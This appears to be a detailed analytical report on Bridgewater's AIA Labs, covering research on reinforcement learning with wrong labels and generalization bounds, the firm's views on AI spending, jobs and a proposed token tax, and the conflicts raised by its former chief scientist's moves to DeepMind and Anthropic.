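Researchers have proposed several changes to GRPO that might compensate for wrong labels. Zhu and Kang tested five of them with half of the labels wrong. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) calls that rate reasonable because text-to-SQL datasets have a similar error rate.

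| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Removes scaling steps that can bias the training |
| DAPO | Skips questions on which every answer earns the same reward, and sets uneven limits on updates |
| TIS | Corrects, up to a limit, for differences between the software that generates the answers and the software that trains the model |
| SAPO | Uses limits on updates that adapt during training |
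| PGFC | Adjusts the rewards to allow for a known rate of errors |

None of the methods consistently beat plain GRPO trained on the same wrong labels, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on correct labels. PGFC had the best chance because Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rate. But knowing that half the labels are wrong doesn't show which ones are. If the right answer to a problem is 15 and the label is 12, PGFC can change the size of the reward, but answering 12 still earns more than answering 15.

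*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) explains why some older methods don't help either. These methods estimate how often one label turns into another, such as "cat" into "dog", but a wrong answer to a mathematics problem could be almost anything.

### Why the studies disagree

Zhu and Kang attribute the difference between the two studies mainly to correct labels mixed in with the wrong ones, but these probably explain only part of it. If 16.4% of the labels were correct, about 84% were wrong. Assuming that accuracy in Zhu and Kang's results falls evenly as the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 100%, the loss at 84% would be about 8.3 points. That is only 1.5 points less than the loss with every label wrong, while the two studies differ by about four points.

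The kind of error matters too. Suppose an automatic check reverses its verdict at random 30% of the time. Right answers then earn a reward 70% of the time and wrong ones 30%, so the model still learns to prefer right answers, only more slowly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) expresses this as

J = share of right answers rewarded − share of wrong answers rewarded

Here J is 0.4. In theory, and in experiments on programming tasks, the model keeps improving as long as J is above zero.

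Zhu and Kang's wrong labels were mistakes the model already tended to make, rather than random ones. It matched them easily and earned an average reward 149% higher than with correct labels, so training did little to push it toward other answers. A reviewer who trusted the training scores would have thought the model with wrong labels was learning faster.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of errors matters more than their number. In one study, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were reversed on a random 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. This is consistent with Zhu and Kang, since random reversals give the model no consistent mistake to learn. But a Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% were reversed, so random errors are not always harmless.

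Mistakes by human labelers are probably somewhere in between, since some are careless and others follow a pattern, like the errors with duplicates in BIRD's queries.

Qwen2.5 is also unusual. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* describes evidence that the model already tended to work through mathematics in computer code, a useful tendency that training could bring out even with poor rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* presents evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen common test problems before. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards steadily improved the model beyond its original ability.

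Part of the earlier finding still holds, because Zhu and Kang's model did better after training on wrong labels than before it when given one attempt at each problem. But rewarding the model merely for putting its answer in the right format worked as well or better, so the wrong labels themselves probably taught it no mathematics. With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong labels solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

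Shao and colleagues last revised their paper in February 2026, a few weeks before Zhu and Kang's appeared, and do not seem to have replied publicly. Zhu and Kang say it is still an open question whether their results apply to tasks without definite answers. Those tasks include much of what Bridgewater would want to teach a model, such as judging which articles are worth an investor's time.

### How a generalization bound works

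Even with perfect labels, a model might memorize its training questions and do badly on new ones. A generalization bound guarantees, with a probability such as 95%, that a model's accuracy on new questions from the same source will be no more than a certain amount below its accuracy in training.

If a single model is chosen in advance, the chance that its accuracy on m random questions exceeds its true accuracy by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. But training searches through a huge number of possible models, and one of them may do well on the questions by luck.

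The number of possibilities depends on how long a description each model needs. If C bits are enough to describe any of them, there are at most 2^C models. Multiplying the chance of a misleading result by 2^C, setting the answer equal to the accepted risk δ and solving for t gives

gap ≤ √((C × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2m)

With 10,000 questions, a 1,000-bit model and a 5% risk, the gap is at most √((693 + 3) ÷ 20,000), or about 0.19. A model that got 85% of its training questions right would therefore get at least 66% of new ones right.

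A model with a billion 16-bit parameters needs 16 billion bits. For that model, the same formula gives a ceiling of about 745, or 74,500 percentage points, on the drop in accuracy. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the ceiling rules nothing out, and mathematicians call such a bound vacuous.

### Shrinking a model to a kilobyte

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, got a useful bound for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters. They only had to describe the changes made by training, because the original model already exists. But even those changes are normally too large for a useful bound. Bridgewater AIA Labs estimates in *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) that the smallest standard set of changes is more than 500 times too large.

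They reduced the size in three steps:

1. They trained a "teacher" model in the usual way, with no strict limit on its size.
2. They trained a "student" to imitate the teacher using on-policy distillation, in which the teacher grades every token the student writes. The student could change only 3,984 numbers.
3. They rounded each of these numbers to one of five values and compressed the result.

The final changes took up between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte. The formula's size penalty depends only on the student, however large the teacher was. Training a small student directly with rewards, which give less detailed feedback, produced bounds about 15% lower.

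Language models choose words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. Zhu and colleagues handled this by treating the random numbers as part of the input. At each step, the program adds a random number to the score of every possible next token and picks the token with the highest total. Once the random numbers are fixed, the model always gives the same answer to the same question. The researchers averaged the results over 64 sets of random numbers per question, which left only a small extra term in the formula.

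The ceilings in this table come from putting their figures into the full formula, with a 5% risk:

| Subject | Training questions | Size of changes | Largest drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 11 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 8 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6 points |

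Even after subtracting these amounts, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points higher than the untrained model's. This is strong evidence that the models learned something that carries over to new questions.

The largest gain was probably on database queries, where the untrained model got only about 5% right. Some of that gain may have come from learning the strict answer format rather than from writing better SQL.

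### How useful the guarantee is

The guarantee applies to the student, which kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. A company would therefore have to give up some accuracy to get the guarantee, and nobody has shown that the method works on the much larger models that companies often use. The lab's document-filtering model, for example, has 235 billion parameters.

An ordinary test is often a better choice. If a company sets aside 10,000 questions and never uses them in training, the formula doesn't need to correct for a search through possible models, so C is zero. The gap is then at most √(3 ÷ 20,000), or 1.2 points, for a model of any size. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result. Their main bound is more useful when the goal is to explain why trained models generalize, or when examples are too valuable to leave out of training.

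The calculation also assumes that the original model was fixed without any knowledge of the training questions. Zhu and colleagues used public collections, and Alibaba may have already trained Qwen3.5 on some of the same questions, in which case the guarantee does not strictly hold. They do not list this possibility among their study's limitations. The risk would be lower for a company that used its own private data.

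### Why it does not cover markets

The guarantee applies only to new questions from the same source as the training questions. The lab says in its post that changing conditions remain an unsolved problem. Bridgewater argues that "markets constantly evolve", so past and future cases are not exchangeable. A bound calculated from data before a financial crisis would not be guaranteed to hold during the crisis.

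Even if markets never changed, there would be too little data. For a model that predicts whether share prices will rise each month, a century of records provides only 1,200 examples. With changes of 3,426 bits, the smallest in the study, the simple formula gives a ceiling of about 100 points, which is useless. For a ceiling of 10 points, the whole model would have to fit into about 30 bits, less than it takes to store four letters of text.

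Zhu and colleagues also tested each model on subjects other than the one it was trained on. In nine of 12 combinations, the guaranteed accuracy was above the untrained model's. Training on mathematics raised it by 25.9 points on general knowledge, but training on database queries lowered it by 4 points on mathematics. These guarantees require examples with known answers from the new subject.

For an investor, the new subject would be the market after a major change. A hundred monthly results would limit the gap to about 12 points, but collecting them would take more than eight years, and the market could easily change again in that time.

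## What the lab and its head say about AI's effect on the economy

Jensen expects AI to keep improving quickly, but he has warned that the companies building it may run short of money. He also wants governments to tax and regulate AI before it displaces millions of workers. AIA Labs has published little economic research, so most of these arguments come from other Bridgewater papers, many of which Jensen co-wrote.

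### The lab's research and the firm's

Bridgewater says that using AI on a large scale gives the lab an unusual view of how AI is changing markets and society. The lab promises to study those changes, both to invest better and to inform the public. But only one of the seven pieces of research on its page, an excerpt from a call Jensen held for the lab in July 2026, is about the economy.

Sekhon was the lab's chief scientist, so the notes he wrote with Jensen can also count as the lab's work. Bridgewater's index of its writing on AI, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists one from January 2025 on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and one from November 2025 on Google's Gemini 3. Each discusses what the new model means for economies and markets.

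New AI models can affect markets immediately. After DeepSeek-R1 came out, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day because investors feared that AI would need fewer of its chips. Gemini 3 raised a different worry for Nvidia, since Google had trained it on chips it had designed itself. Bridgewater describes its note on Gemini 3 as "quick thoughts", so it is closer to commentary than to research.

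The firm's general research includes the January 2026 paper on AI spending, by Jensen, Danny DeBois and Adam Zimbler, and the policy paper that followed in August. This research isn't sharply separated from the lab's work, because Jensen runs the lab and also oversees Pure Alpha.

### How AI spending supports growth

In May 2024 Jensen argued that investment in AI was not yet a major source of economic growth, but that it could shape the business cycle well before most companies used AI productively. The January 2026 paper predicted that this spending would significantly support US growth in the coming years, and argued that market prices did not yet reflect many of its indirect effects. One possible effect is inflation, since data centers compete with other buyers for chips and electricity.

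Within weeks, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced much larger investment plans. In *How We’re Processing AI’s More Dangerous Phase*, Jensen expected the four to spend $650 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025.

The $240 billion increase in spending equals about 0.8% of the roughly $31 trillion the US economy produces a year, so it could add at most about 0.8 percentage points to growth before adjusting for inflation. The true figure is lower because the companies build some data centers abroad and import many of their chips, and imports don't count as American output. If half the money went abroad, the contribution would be about 0.4 points.

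Growth depends on the increase in spending rather than its level. If the four companies spent $650 billion again in 2027, they would add nothing to that year's growth, and a return to $410 billion would subtract as much as the earlier increase had added. An economy that relies on this spending therefore needs it to keep rising, but the companies can no longer pay for all of it from their own profits. Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater flags risks in Big Tech’s AI funding model* reports that Jensen saw a "reasonable probability" of a bubble as companies turned to outside investors.

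Jensen did not expect a fall in share prices to stop the spending. In *The AI Capex Boom Is Shifting*, he described a "resource grab" in which companies believe so much is at stake that they will stop only if they lose faith in reaching their goal. But lenders and shareholders might lose faith first. Bridgewater later warned, in an analysis covered on the website of the American radio station WDEZ, that the expansion depends on investors' willingness to finance it.

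The 2024 prediction has held up well. By June 2026, fewer than 20% of American firms reported using AI in the previous two weeks, yet Jensen judged that AI spending was already meaningfully supporting the economy. His September 2024 forecast that an AI bubble was still to come remains unproven.

### The warning of July 2026

In the lab's call for the second quarter, Jensen said that AI models were still improving but that the companies making them faced new dangers. Bridgewater's *A Critical Time for AI* (2026) summarizes his argument that regulation, trouble getting customers to adopt AI and competition from cheaper models could slow these companies' revenue growth. He also expected them to face a "looming crunch" for capital soon. The two problems would reinforce each other, because a company whose sales disappoint needs more outside money just as investors become less willing to provide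 it.

Forward Future's *AI Taxes, Chatbot Loops, the AI Energy Shock* (2026) gives revenue figures that came out in August. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was over $11.5 billion, more than 14 times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI's had reached a rate of more than $40 billion a year, about double its 2025 level. These figures seem to contradict Jensen's forecast of slower growth, but Anthropic's quarter ended before he spoke, so its revenue is weak evidence against the forecast. In December Fortune cited reports that OpenAI's revenue growth was stagnating, which is better evidence for his view.

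The shortage of capital had not occurred by early December. In August The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 21, 2026* (2026) described talks in which the chip designer Broadcom sought more than $60 billion, and perhaps $100 billion, to finance AI chips for Anthropic and others. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November by selling shares to the public, the largest such sale on record. Investors have so far provided the money, but companies that need sums like these are vulnerable if investors change their minds.

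Three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI were before Congress in early December, and none had become law, according to the newsletter Transformer. New rules may be more likely in 2027. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and that Anthropic's chief executive wants a legal speed limit on AI systems that build their successors.

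The lab's own work supports the point about cheaper models. Its document-filtering model, based on a free open model, beat the leading general models and cost far less. Companies that do the same spend less with OpenAI or Anthropic.

### How many jobs AI might displace

In June 2026 Jensen thought the risk of a sharp rise in job losses that year was modest. Jensen gave several reasons in *Assessing AI's Near-Term Effects on the Labor Market*. Few firms used AI deeply enough to replace workers, and a shortage of computing power made AI expensive and sometimes unreliable. Firms also needed to hire people to install AI. Companies often wait for a downturn before they replace workers with technology, but demand was strong.

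He relied partly on a Census Bureau survey in which more than 90% of the firms using AI said it had not affected their employment in the previous six months. Among the rest, more had added workers than had cut them. Such a survey can miss some effects. A new company that uses AI to take business from an older one may report that it is hiring, while the older company blames its layoffs on weak sales.

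Two months later, Jensen and Bar Dea cited an internal estimate that AI could displace 18% of current American jobs within five years, according to Forward Future. American payrolls have about 160 million jobs, so that would be about 29 million jobs, or nearly six million a year, compared with the roughly 20 million people US employers normally lay off or dismiss each year. Jensen and Bar Dea also expect new jobs, particularly in work built around human relationships, so the estimate doesn't mean that 18% of workers would end up unemployed.

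The two forecasts are compatible because one covers a few months and the other five years, but the second requires a large change. The June analysis found that the one-fifth of industries most exposed to AI employed about 15% of American workers. Even if every job in those industries disappeared, the loss would fall short of 18%.

### The proposed tax on AI use

Jensen, Bar Dea, DeBois and Alexa Rozario set out their policies in *Our Thoughts on What Is Likely the Most Important Policy Decision of Our Lifetime*, published in Bridgewater's *Research & Insights* on August 4, 2026. Guest essays by Jensen and Bar Dea followed in The New York Times that month and The Economist in October, according to Bridgewater's *Greg Jensen*. HedgeCo's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* (2026), citing the New York Post, reports that the firm also discussed its ideas informally with policymakers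 from both parties in Washington.

The main proposal is a 35% "token tax" on AI use, named after the tokens in which AI companies measure it. The argument is that spending on tokens is the nearest thing to wages for a machine. Federal payroll taxes take about $15 from $100 of wages, split between the employer and the worker, while $100 spent on AI bears no such tax, so companies have a tax reason to choose AI over a worker. The token tax would add $35 to that $100 of AI spending. This is more than the payroll tax, but workers also pay income tax.

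The government would use the money to buy shares in leading AI companies and give the shares directly to citizens. Jensen prefers this to a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, because politicians would have less control over how and when people benefit. Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership* adds that the revenue could also reduce taxes on workers and support people who lose their jobs, though this would leave less money for shares.

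Jensen also wants closer supervision of any company that controls more than about 5% of American or global AI computing capacity. He compares this with the stricter rules for banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system. Regulators would regularly interview employees of AI companies about the risks of new models.

Which companies the rule covered would depend largely on what "controls" means. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, so a rule that counted only owners might cover those two and leave Anthropic out. Capacity is also an imperfect measure of danger, since a company with 2% of the total could still train a dangerous model. The proposed interviews would help with this problem if they included smaller companies.

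### How much the tax would raise

Bridgewater estimates that the tax could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030. The basic formula is

revenue = tax rate × taxable spending

The spending needed is therefore $600 billion ÷ 0.35, or about $1.7 trillion. It is unclear from the press reports whether the $600 billion is for 2030 alone or a total for the years up to then, which makes a large difference.

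In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of about $86 billion a year, counting four times Anthropic's second quarter. If that is the starting point, the two readings require these growth rates:

| Meaning of "$600 billion by 2030" | Spending in 2030 | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2030 alone | $1.7 trillion | 111% |
| Total revenue from 2027 to 2030 | about $830 billion | 76% |

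The real starting point could be higher, because other companies sell AI too, or lower, because an American tax might not cover customers abroad. Either growth rate is possible after a year in which OpenAI's revenue doubled and Anthropic's rose far more. But a week before the policy paper appeared, Jensen warned that revenue growth might slow, in which case the tax would raise much less.

The tax would also discourage some use. If customers would have spent $1.7 trillion without it, and kept to the same budget after prices rose by 35%, the government would collect $444 billion, a quarter less than Bridgewater's figure, and AI companies would receive about $1.27 trillion.

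Even the full $600 billion would come to only about $1,800 per person in the United States. If the tax raised that much every year, people would gradually build up a significant holding, but one year's shares would replace only a small part of a lost salary.

### Measuring AI use

Critics doubt that governments could measure AI use well enough to tax it. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants a similar tax to pay for a jobs program, replies in The American Prospect that AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose collecting the tax at the point of sale, so that it applies where people use AI, regardless of where the computers are. They think governments could enforce it with existing systems for monitoring computing power.

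This answers the objection for ordinary sales. A tax on the price also avoids having to define a standard token, which would be difficult because each model divides text differently. It is harder to tax a company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines, since there is no sale. A 35% tax would give companies another reason to run open models themselves.

### Buying shares with public money

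Another objection is that buying AI companies' shares would give the industry more public support. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and the government buys a fifth of it from existing shareholders. Citizens receive the shares, but the shareholders receive $200 billion in cash, and the purchases probably raise the value of the shares they keep. If the company sells new shares instead, it receives the $200 billion.

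LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* describes an alternative in which companies pay the tax in newly issued shares. In the same example, the company would issue one new share for every four that exist and give the new shares to a public trust. The public would again own a fifth, but nobody would receive cash for it. There is a precedent for collecting a tax in something other than money, since the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect one in oyster shells in 1929. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking 50% of the largest AI companies, a stake worth an estimated $7 trillion.

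Jensen argues for direct ownership in reply to people who prefer cash payments, but he doesn't explain why the government should buy the shares when it could have companies pay a tax in shares. Buying them, as in Bridgewater's version, would be better for existing shareholders and so probably easier to pass into law.

### Bridgewater's own interests

Bridgewater says it would have to pay the taxes and follow the rules it recommends. The tax would cost the firm something, since the lab uses a great deal of AI, but the closer supervision would not apply because Bridgewater controls far less than 5% of the world's computing capacity.

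Observers told the New York Post that Bridgewater's investments in AI would benefit if the public accepted the technology more easily. Jensen was an early investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If he still holds shares in them, a government program to buy shares in leading AI companies could raise the value of his stakes, though the tax would lower it by reducing the companies' sales.

Readers of Bridgewater's research can't tell which outcomes would benefit the firm at any given time. According to the legal notice on Jensen's labor market paper, the firm may have a significant financial interest in the investments it discusses, and its actual positions "may, and often will" differ from its published conclusions.

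## Sekhon's departure and what followed

Sekhon left AIA Labs in March 2026 to become chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and he joined Bridgewater's board of directors at the same time. Eight months later he moved to Anthropic. The lab still publishes research and its fund still makes money, but both depend largely on work that began while he was there, so it is hard to tell from them how much the lab needed him.

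### DeepMind, then Anthropic

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, announced the appointment on LinkedIn on March 18. According to CRN, he wrote that Sekhon would "partner with me on strategy cutting across research, commercialization, policy and more". Sekhon wrote in his own post that he was joining because he considered DeepMind "the frontier lab best positioned to develop AGI safely to empower humans". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.

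The partnership with Hassabis was short. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis was stepping down during a major restructuring, which followed delays to new models and several senior departures.

On November 16, Sekhon announced on X that he had left DeepMind and joined Anthropic, according to *谷歌DeepMind首席战略官加入Anthropic* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Jiemian News (界面新闻). An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the hire, according to *谷歌DeepMind战略主管Jasjeet Sekhon跳槽加入Anthropic* (2026), from the financial news service Cailian Press (财联社). Sekhon wrote that his job was to get Claude models to reason with intellectual rigor. The Chinese reports translate his words, so the original may differ slightly. Neither report gives a reason for the change. The new job sounds closer to his work at AIA Labs than corporate strategy was, since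 the lab also wants language models that reason soundly.

### How close he was to the trading

Sen reports, without giving a source, that Sekhon had no investing responsibilities at Bridgewater, but his colleagues' job titles support this. Jensen is the lab's managing chief investment officer, Simon leads its investment strategy, and Lozinski co-leads its investment research.

However, Bridgewater's advertisement for an engineer, online six days before the announcement, described the lab's team as led by both Jensen and Sekhon and its purpose as using AI "to generate returns in markets". In a fund whose decisions rest mainly on machine learning, the person who directs the science can influence trades without approving them. For example, if Sekhon chose the statistical method that the system uses to test theories, his choice affected every position that resulted from those tests.

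Sen's statement probably means that Sekhon didn't manage money or approve trades. A sudden change in the fund after March is therefore less likely, but a gradual one is still possible if the system improves more slowly without him.

### Who took over

Bridgewater does not appear to have named a new chief scientist or head of AI. The closest to a successor is Theo Saarinen, who joined the lab full time in 2023 as a senior research scientist. Bridgewater says he has been the lab's chief research officer "since 2026" and leads its research agenda, which focuses on long-term scientific bets. The firm doesn't give the month, so he may have taken the job before Sekhon left. His title also covers only the lab, whereas Sekhon was chief scientist and head of AI for all of Bridgewater.

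By the end of July 2026, Linsky had also moved from the lab to Pure Alpha's side of the firm, where Bridgewater says his job includes extending the technology he built at the lab. Two of the lab's early technical leaders had stopped working there day to day within a fairly short time, although Linsky's new job suggests that the firm wanted more of the lab's technology.

There has been less change among the investors. Bridgewater's *Oliver Simon* gives Simon's title as head of AI and machine learning investment strategy. In July 2026 Bridgewater still called Lozinski co-head of that strategy, the title she had in 2025. The two titles are not quite consistent, most likely because of loose wording about a job they share. There are no public reports of other senior people leaving the lab.

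In December 2026 the lab's web page named only Jensen as its leader. The contrast with the March advertisement may mean little, because these are different documents and the page may not have named Sekhon earlier either. The page may still reflect his influence. In his farewell post, he called markets "the ultimate game" and wrote that they cannot be solved and that their benchmarks cannot be saturated. Bridgewater's page makes the same three points in almost the same words, so either he helped write it or he borrowed from it.

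### What the lab has published since

The lab's page lists seven pieces of research, and six of them came out after Sekhon left.

| Published in 2026 | Subject | Authors or presenters |
|---|---|---|
| May 19 | Pocket Analyst Tool | McManus, Ran and Weight |
| June 30 | Judging documents | Su, Kevin Zhu, Xiao, Alur and Kang |
| July 20 | Accuracy on unseen data | Alur, Kang and Yuxuan Zhu |
| July 28 | Risks to AI companies | Jensen |
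| August 3 | Wrong labels | Kang and Yuxuan Zhu |
| August 27 | Database queries | Kang, Jin, Yuxuan Zhu and Choi |

Research takes months, so much of the work the lab published after Sekhon left must have started under him, and the number of publications since then doesn't show that the lab did better without its chief scientist. Investors had been using the Pocket Analyst Tool for several months when the team presented it in May. The paper on wrong labels first appeared around March, so its authors probably ran most of the experiments while Sekhon was still at the firm. The document study includes tests of a Claude model that Anthropic released on May 28, so the team was still running experiments ten weeks after he left, but the slow work of collecting and correcting labels presumably came first.

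Sekhon co-wrote the 2025 report on the AIA Forecaster with 13 others, but his name is not on any of the six later pieces. This could mean that he had little to do with those projects even when he ran the lab's science, or that his name was removed when he changed employers. Kang co-wrote all four technical papers. Judging by the bylines alone, losing Kang would hurt the lab's published research more than losing Sekhon.

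Bylines are a poor guide to what Sekhon contributed, though. The lab calls causal reasoning its foundation, and causal inference is his specialty, yet none of the seven pieces is mainly about it. Any work he did in that area for the trading system was private before he left and still is, so the publications wouldn't show whether that work has declined.

The page has had no new items since August 27. The gap isn't yet worrying, because more than six months passed between the Forecaster report in November 2025 and the next item in May 2026. Alur and Yuan also published a paper on consistent forecasts in November 2026.

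### Whether the fund's returns can show his effect

The AIA Macro fund gained 16.4% in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Sekhon was at Bridgewater for the first 11 weeks of that period. The fund returned about 7.7% in the third quarter, the only period entirely after he left for which a return can be calculated.

Suppose that losing him really did reduce the fund's average return, and that an analyst tries to detect this by comparing the years before March 2026 with the years after. The uncertainty in the difference is

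volatility × √(1/years before + 1/years after)

The fund had been running for about 2.3 years when Sekhon left, and about half a year had passed by September 29. If its volatility is 15%, as the "15" in its name suggests, the difference between its average annual returns before and after he left has a standard error of about 23 percentage points. By the usual standard of two standard errors, the average would have to change by about 46 points a year before anyone could be confident that the change wasn't due to chance.

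Waiting longer would help only to a limited extent, because the period before Sekhon left will always be 2.3 years. Even after a century, the uncertainty would still be about 10 points, so this comparison could not detect a change smaller than 20 points a year. It would miss a loss of five points a year, which would matter a great deal to clients.

Comparing the fund with Pure Alpha would remove the effect of market conditions that helped or hurt both. The AIA fund trailed Pure Alpha by about 21 points in 2025 but by only two in the first nine months of 2026. Pure Alpha's extraordinary 2025 explains the narrower gap much better than Sekhon's departure does. The two funds also share a chief investment officer and some of the lab's tools, so both might do worse if the lab's science declined.

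The system that traded in the summer of 2026 was mostly the one that Sekhon's team had built by the spring, so if it did well, part of the credit is his. The effects of his absence would show later, when the lab has to replace parts of the system with something better.

No one can observe what the lab would have done in 2026 if Sekhon had stayed, which is the usual problem in his own field. Researchers often get around it by finding similar cases in which the event didn't happen. Here they would need hedge funds with comparable AI labs that kept their chief scientists, and those funds don't publish enough to make the comparison.

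### Loss or handover

The facts fit two different accounts. In one, the lab lost the scientist who had shared its leadership, and it filled only part of his job. Bridgewater thought his position important enough to name him alongside Jensen when recruiting. A well-known academic also attracts other scientists, and the lab says on its page that it is still recruiting scientists who could work at leading AI companies. If Sekhon preferred such a company, others may too.

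In the other account, a founder handed over an organization that could run without him. Saarinen had three years' experience there, the senior investors stayed, and Jensen had been in charge throughout. The board seat would then keep Sekhon's advice available. It also suggests that he and the firm parted on good terms.

The second account seems closer to the truth for 2026, because the lab kept its investors, published steadily and expanded its work with Pure Alpha. But a director cannot replace a chief scientist, because boards typically meet only a few times a year to discuss strategy, budgets and senior appointments, and a director with a full-time job elsewhere is unlikely to notice a flaw in a statistical test. Whether the lab has lost scientific direction will become clearer when the results of Saarinen's long-term bets are known.

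### A director who works for an AI company

Sekhon's board seat was public from the start. In his announcement, quoted by the Indian magazine Business Today, Hassabis said that Sekhon had worked at Bridgewater, "where he now joins the board". Bridgewater's June 2026 profile of Sekhon lists both positions. The reports of his move to Anthropic do not mention the board, and neither company seems to have announced whether he is still on it.

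The obvious concern is inside information. A chief strategy officer at DeepMind would know about new models, chip orders and spending plans before investors did. Bridgewater trades the shares of individual companies as well as whole markets, and it describes some of the strategies that Simon developed with Jensen as a significant part of that trading. American law forbids trading on important unpublished information that someone has passed on in breach of a duty, and requires investment advisers to have written policies against misusing such information.

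Suppose Sekhon had learned at DeepMind that Google was about to cancel a large order of Nvidia's chips. If he had told Jensen, and Bridgewater had sold Nvidia shares before the news came out, both men could have broken the law. Firms often guard against this with a restricted list of companies whose shares their staff may not trade.

A restricted list works less well for a macro fund. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to invest between $175 billion and $185 billion in 2026, according to CRN. That is more than a quarter of the $650 billion that Jensen expected from the four largest spenders, and his forecasts of American growth depend partly on the total. Someone who knew early that Alphabet would cut its plans could profit by trading bonds or a stock index, without trading Alphabet's own shares. Keeping the director out of any discussion of the subject would be safer, but AI is now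 a large part of the Bridgewater board's work.

Sekhon could also bring information from Bridgewater to Anthropic. He knows which tasks the best language models failed at Bridgewater and what the lab did about them. Anthropic sells a version of Claude for financial firms, so this knowledge could help it build a product for Bridgewater's competitors. His duty of confidentiality to Bridgewater presumably forbids him to share its methods, but anyone would find it hard to separate a former employer's secrets from general experience.

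Anthropic is the more awkward employer in some ways. The lab has used Claude since 2023, so a director who works for Anthropic would have a conflict of interest whenever the board discussed which AI supplier to pay. Jensen, who also sits on the board, was one of Anthropic's early investors. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so Bridgewater can now trade them. On the other hand, someone who works on how Claude reasons may see less of the company's finances than a chief strategy officer would.

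There is little sign that the tie to Google softened Bridgewater's public views. Jensen and Bar Dea published their proposals for taxing and supervising AI while Sekhon was at DeepMind, and the closer supervision would almost certainly apply to Google. Bridgewater's profile of Jensen lists several other interviews and essays from that autumn in which he made the same case. Sekhon and Jensen's earlier note on Gemini 3 is more delicate, because it came out less than four months before Sekhon took a job with the unit that had made the model. Nothing suggests that he was already discussing the job when he wrote the note, but readers would have wanted to know if he was.

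Bridgewater's job advertisement required applicants to disclose whether they sat on a public company's board, worked for a competitor or belonged to an expert network, a service that pays people with inside knowledge of an industry to talk to investors. A Bridgewater director who works for an AI company poses much the same risk as a member of an expert network, but he also helps oversee the firm.

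Hassabis, Sekhon and Bridgewater didn't mention any safeguards in their statements about the move. The firms may well have agreed that Sekhon would leave the room for certain discussions, or that he would never see the funds' positions, since such arrangements are common and usually private. Clients could reasonably ask Bridgewater which apply, and whether it revised them when he went to Anthropic.
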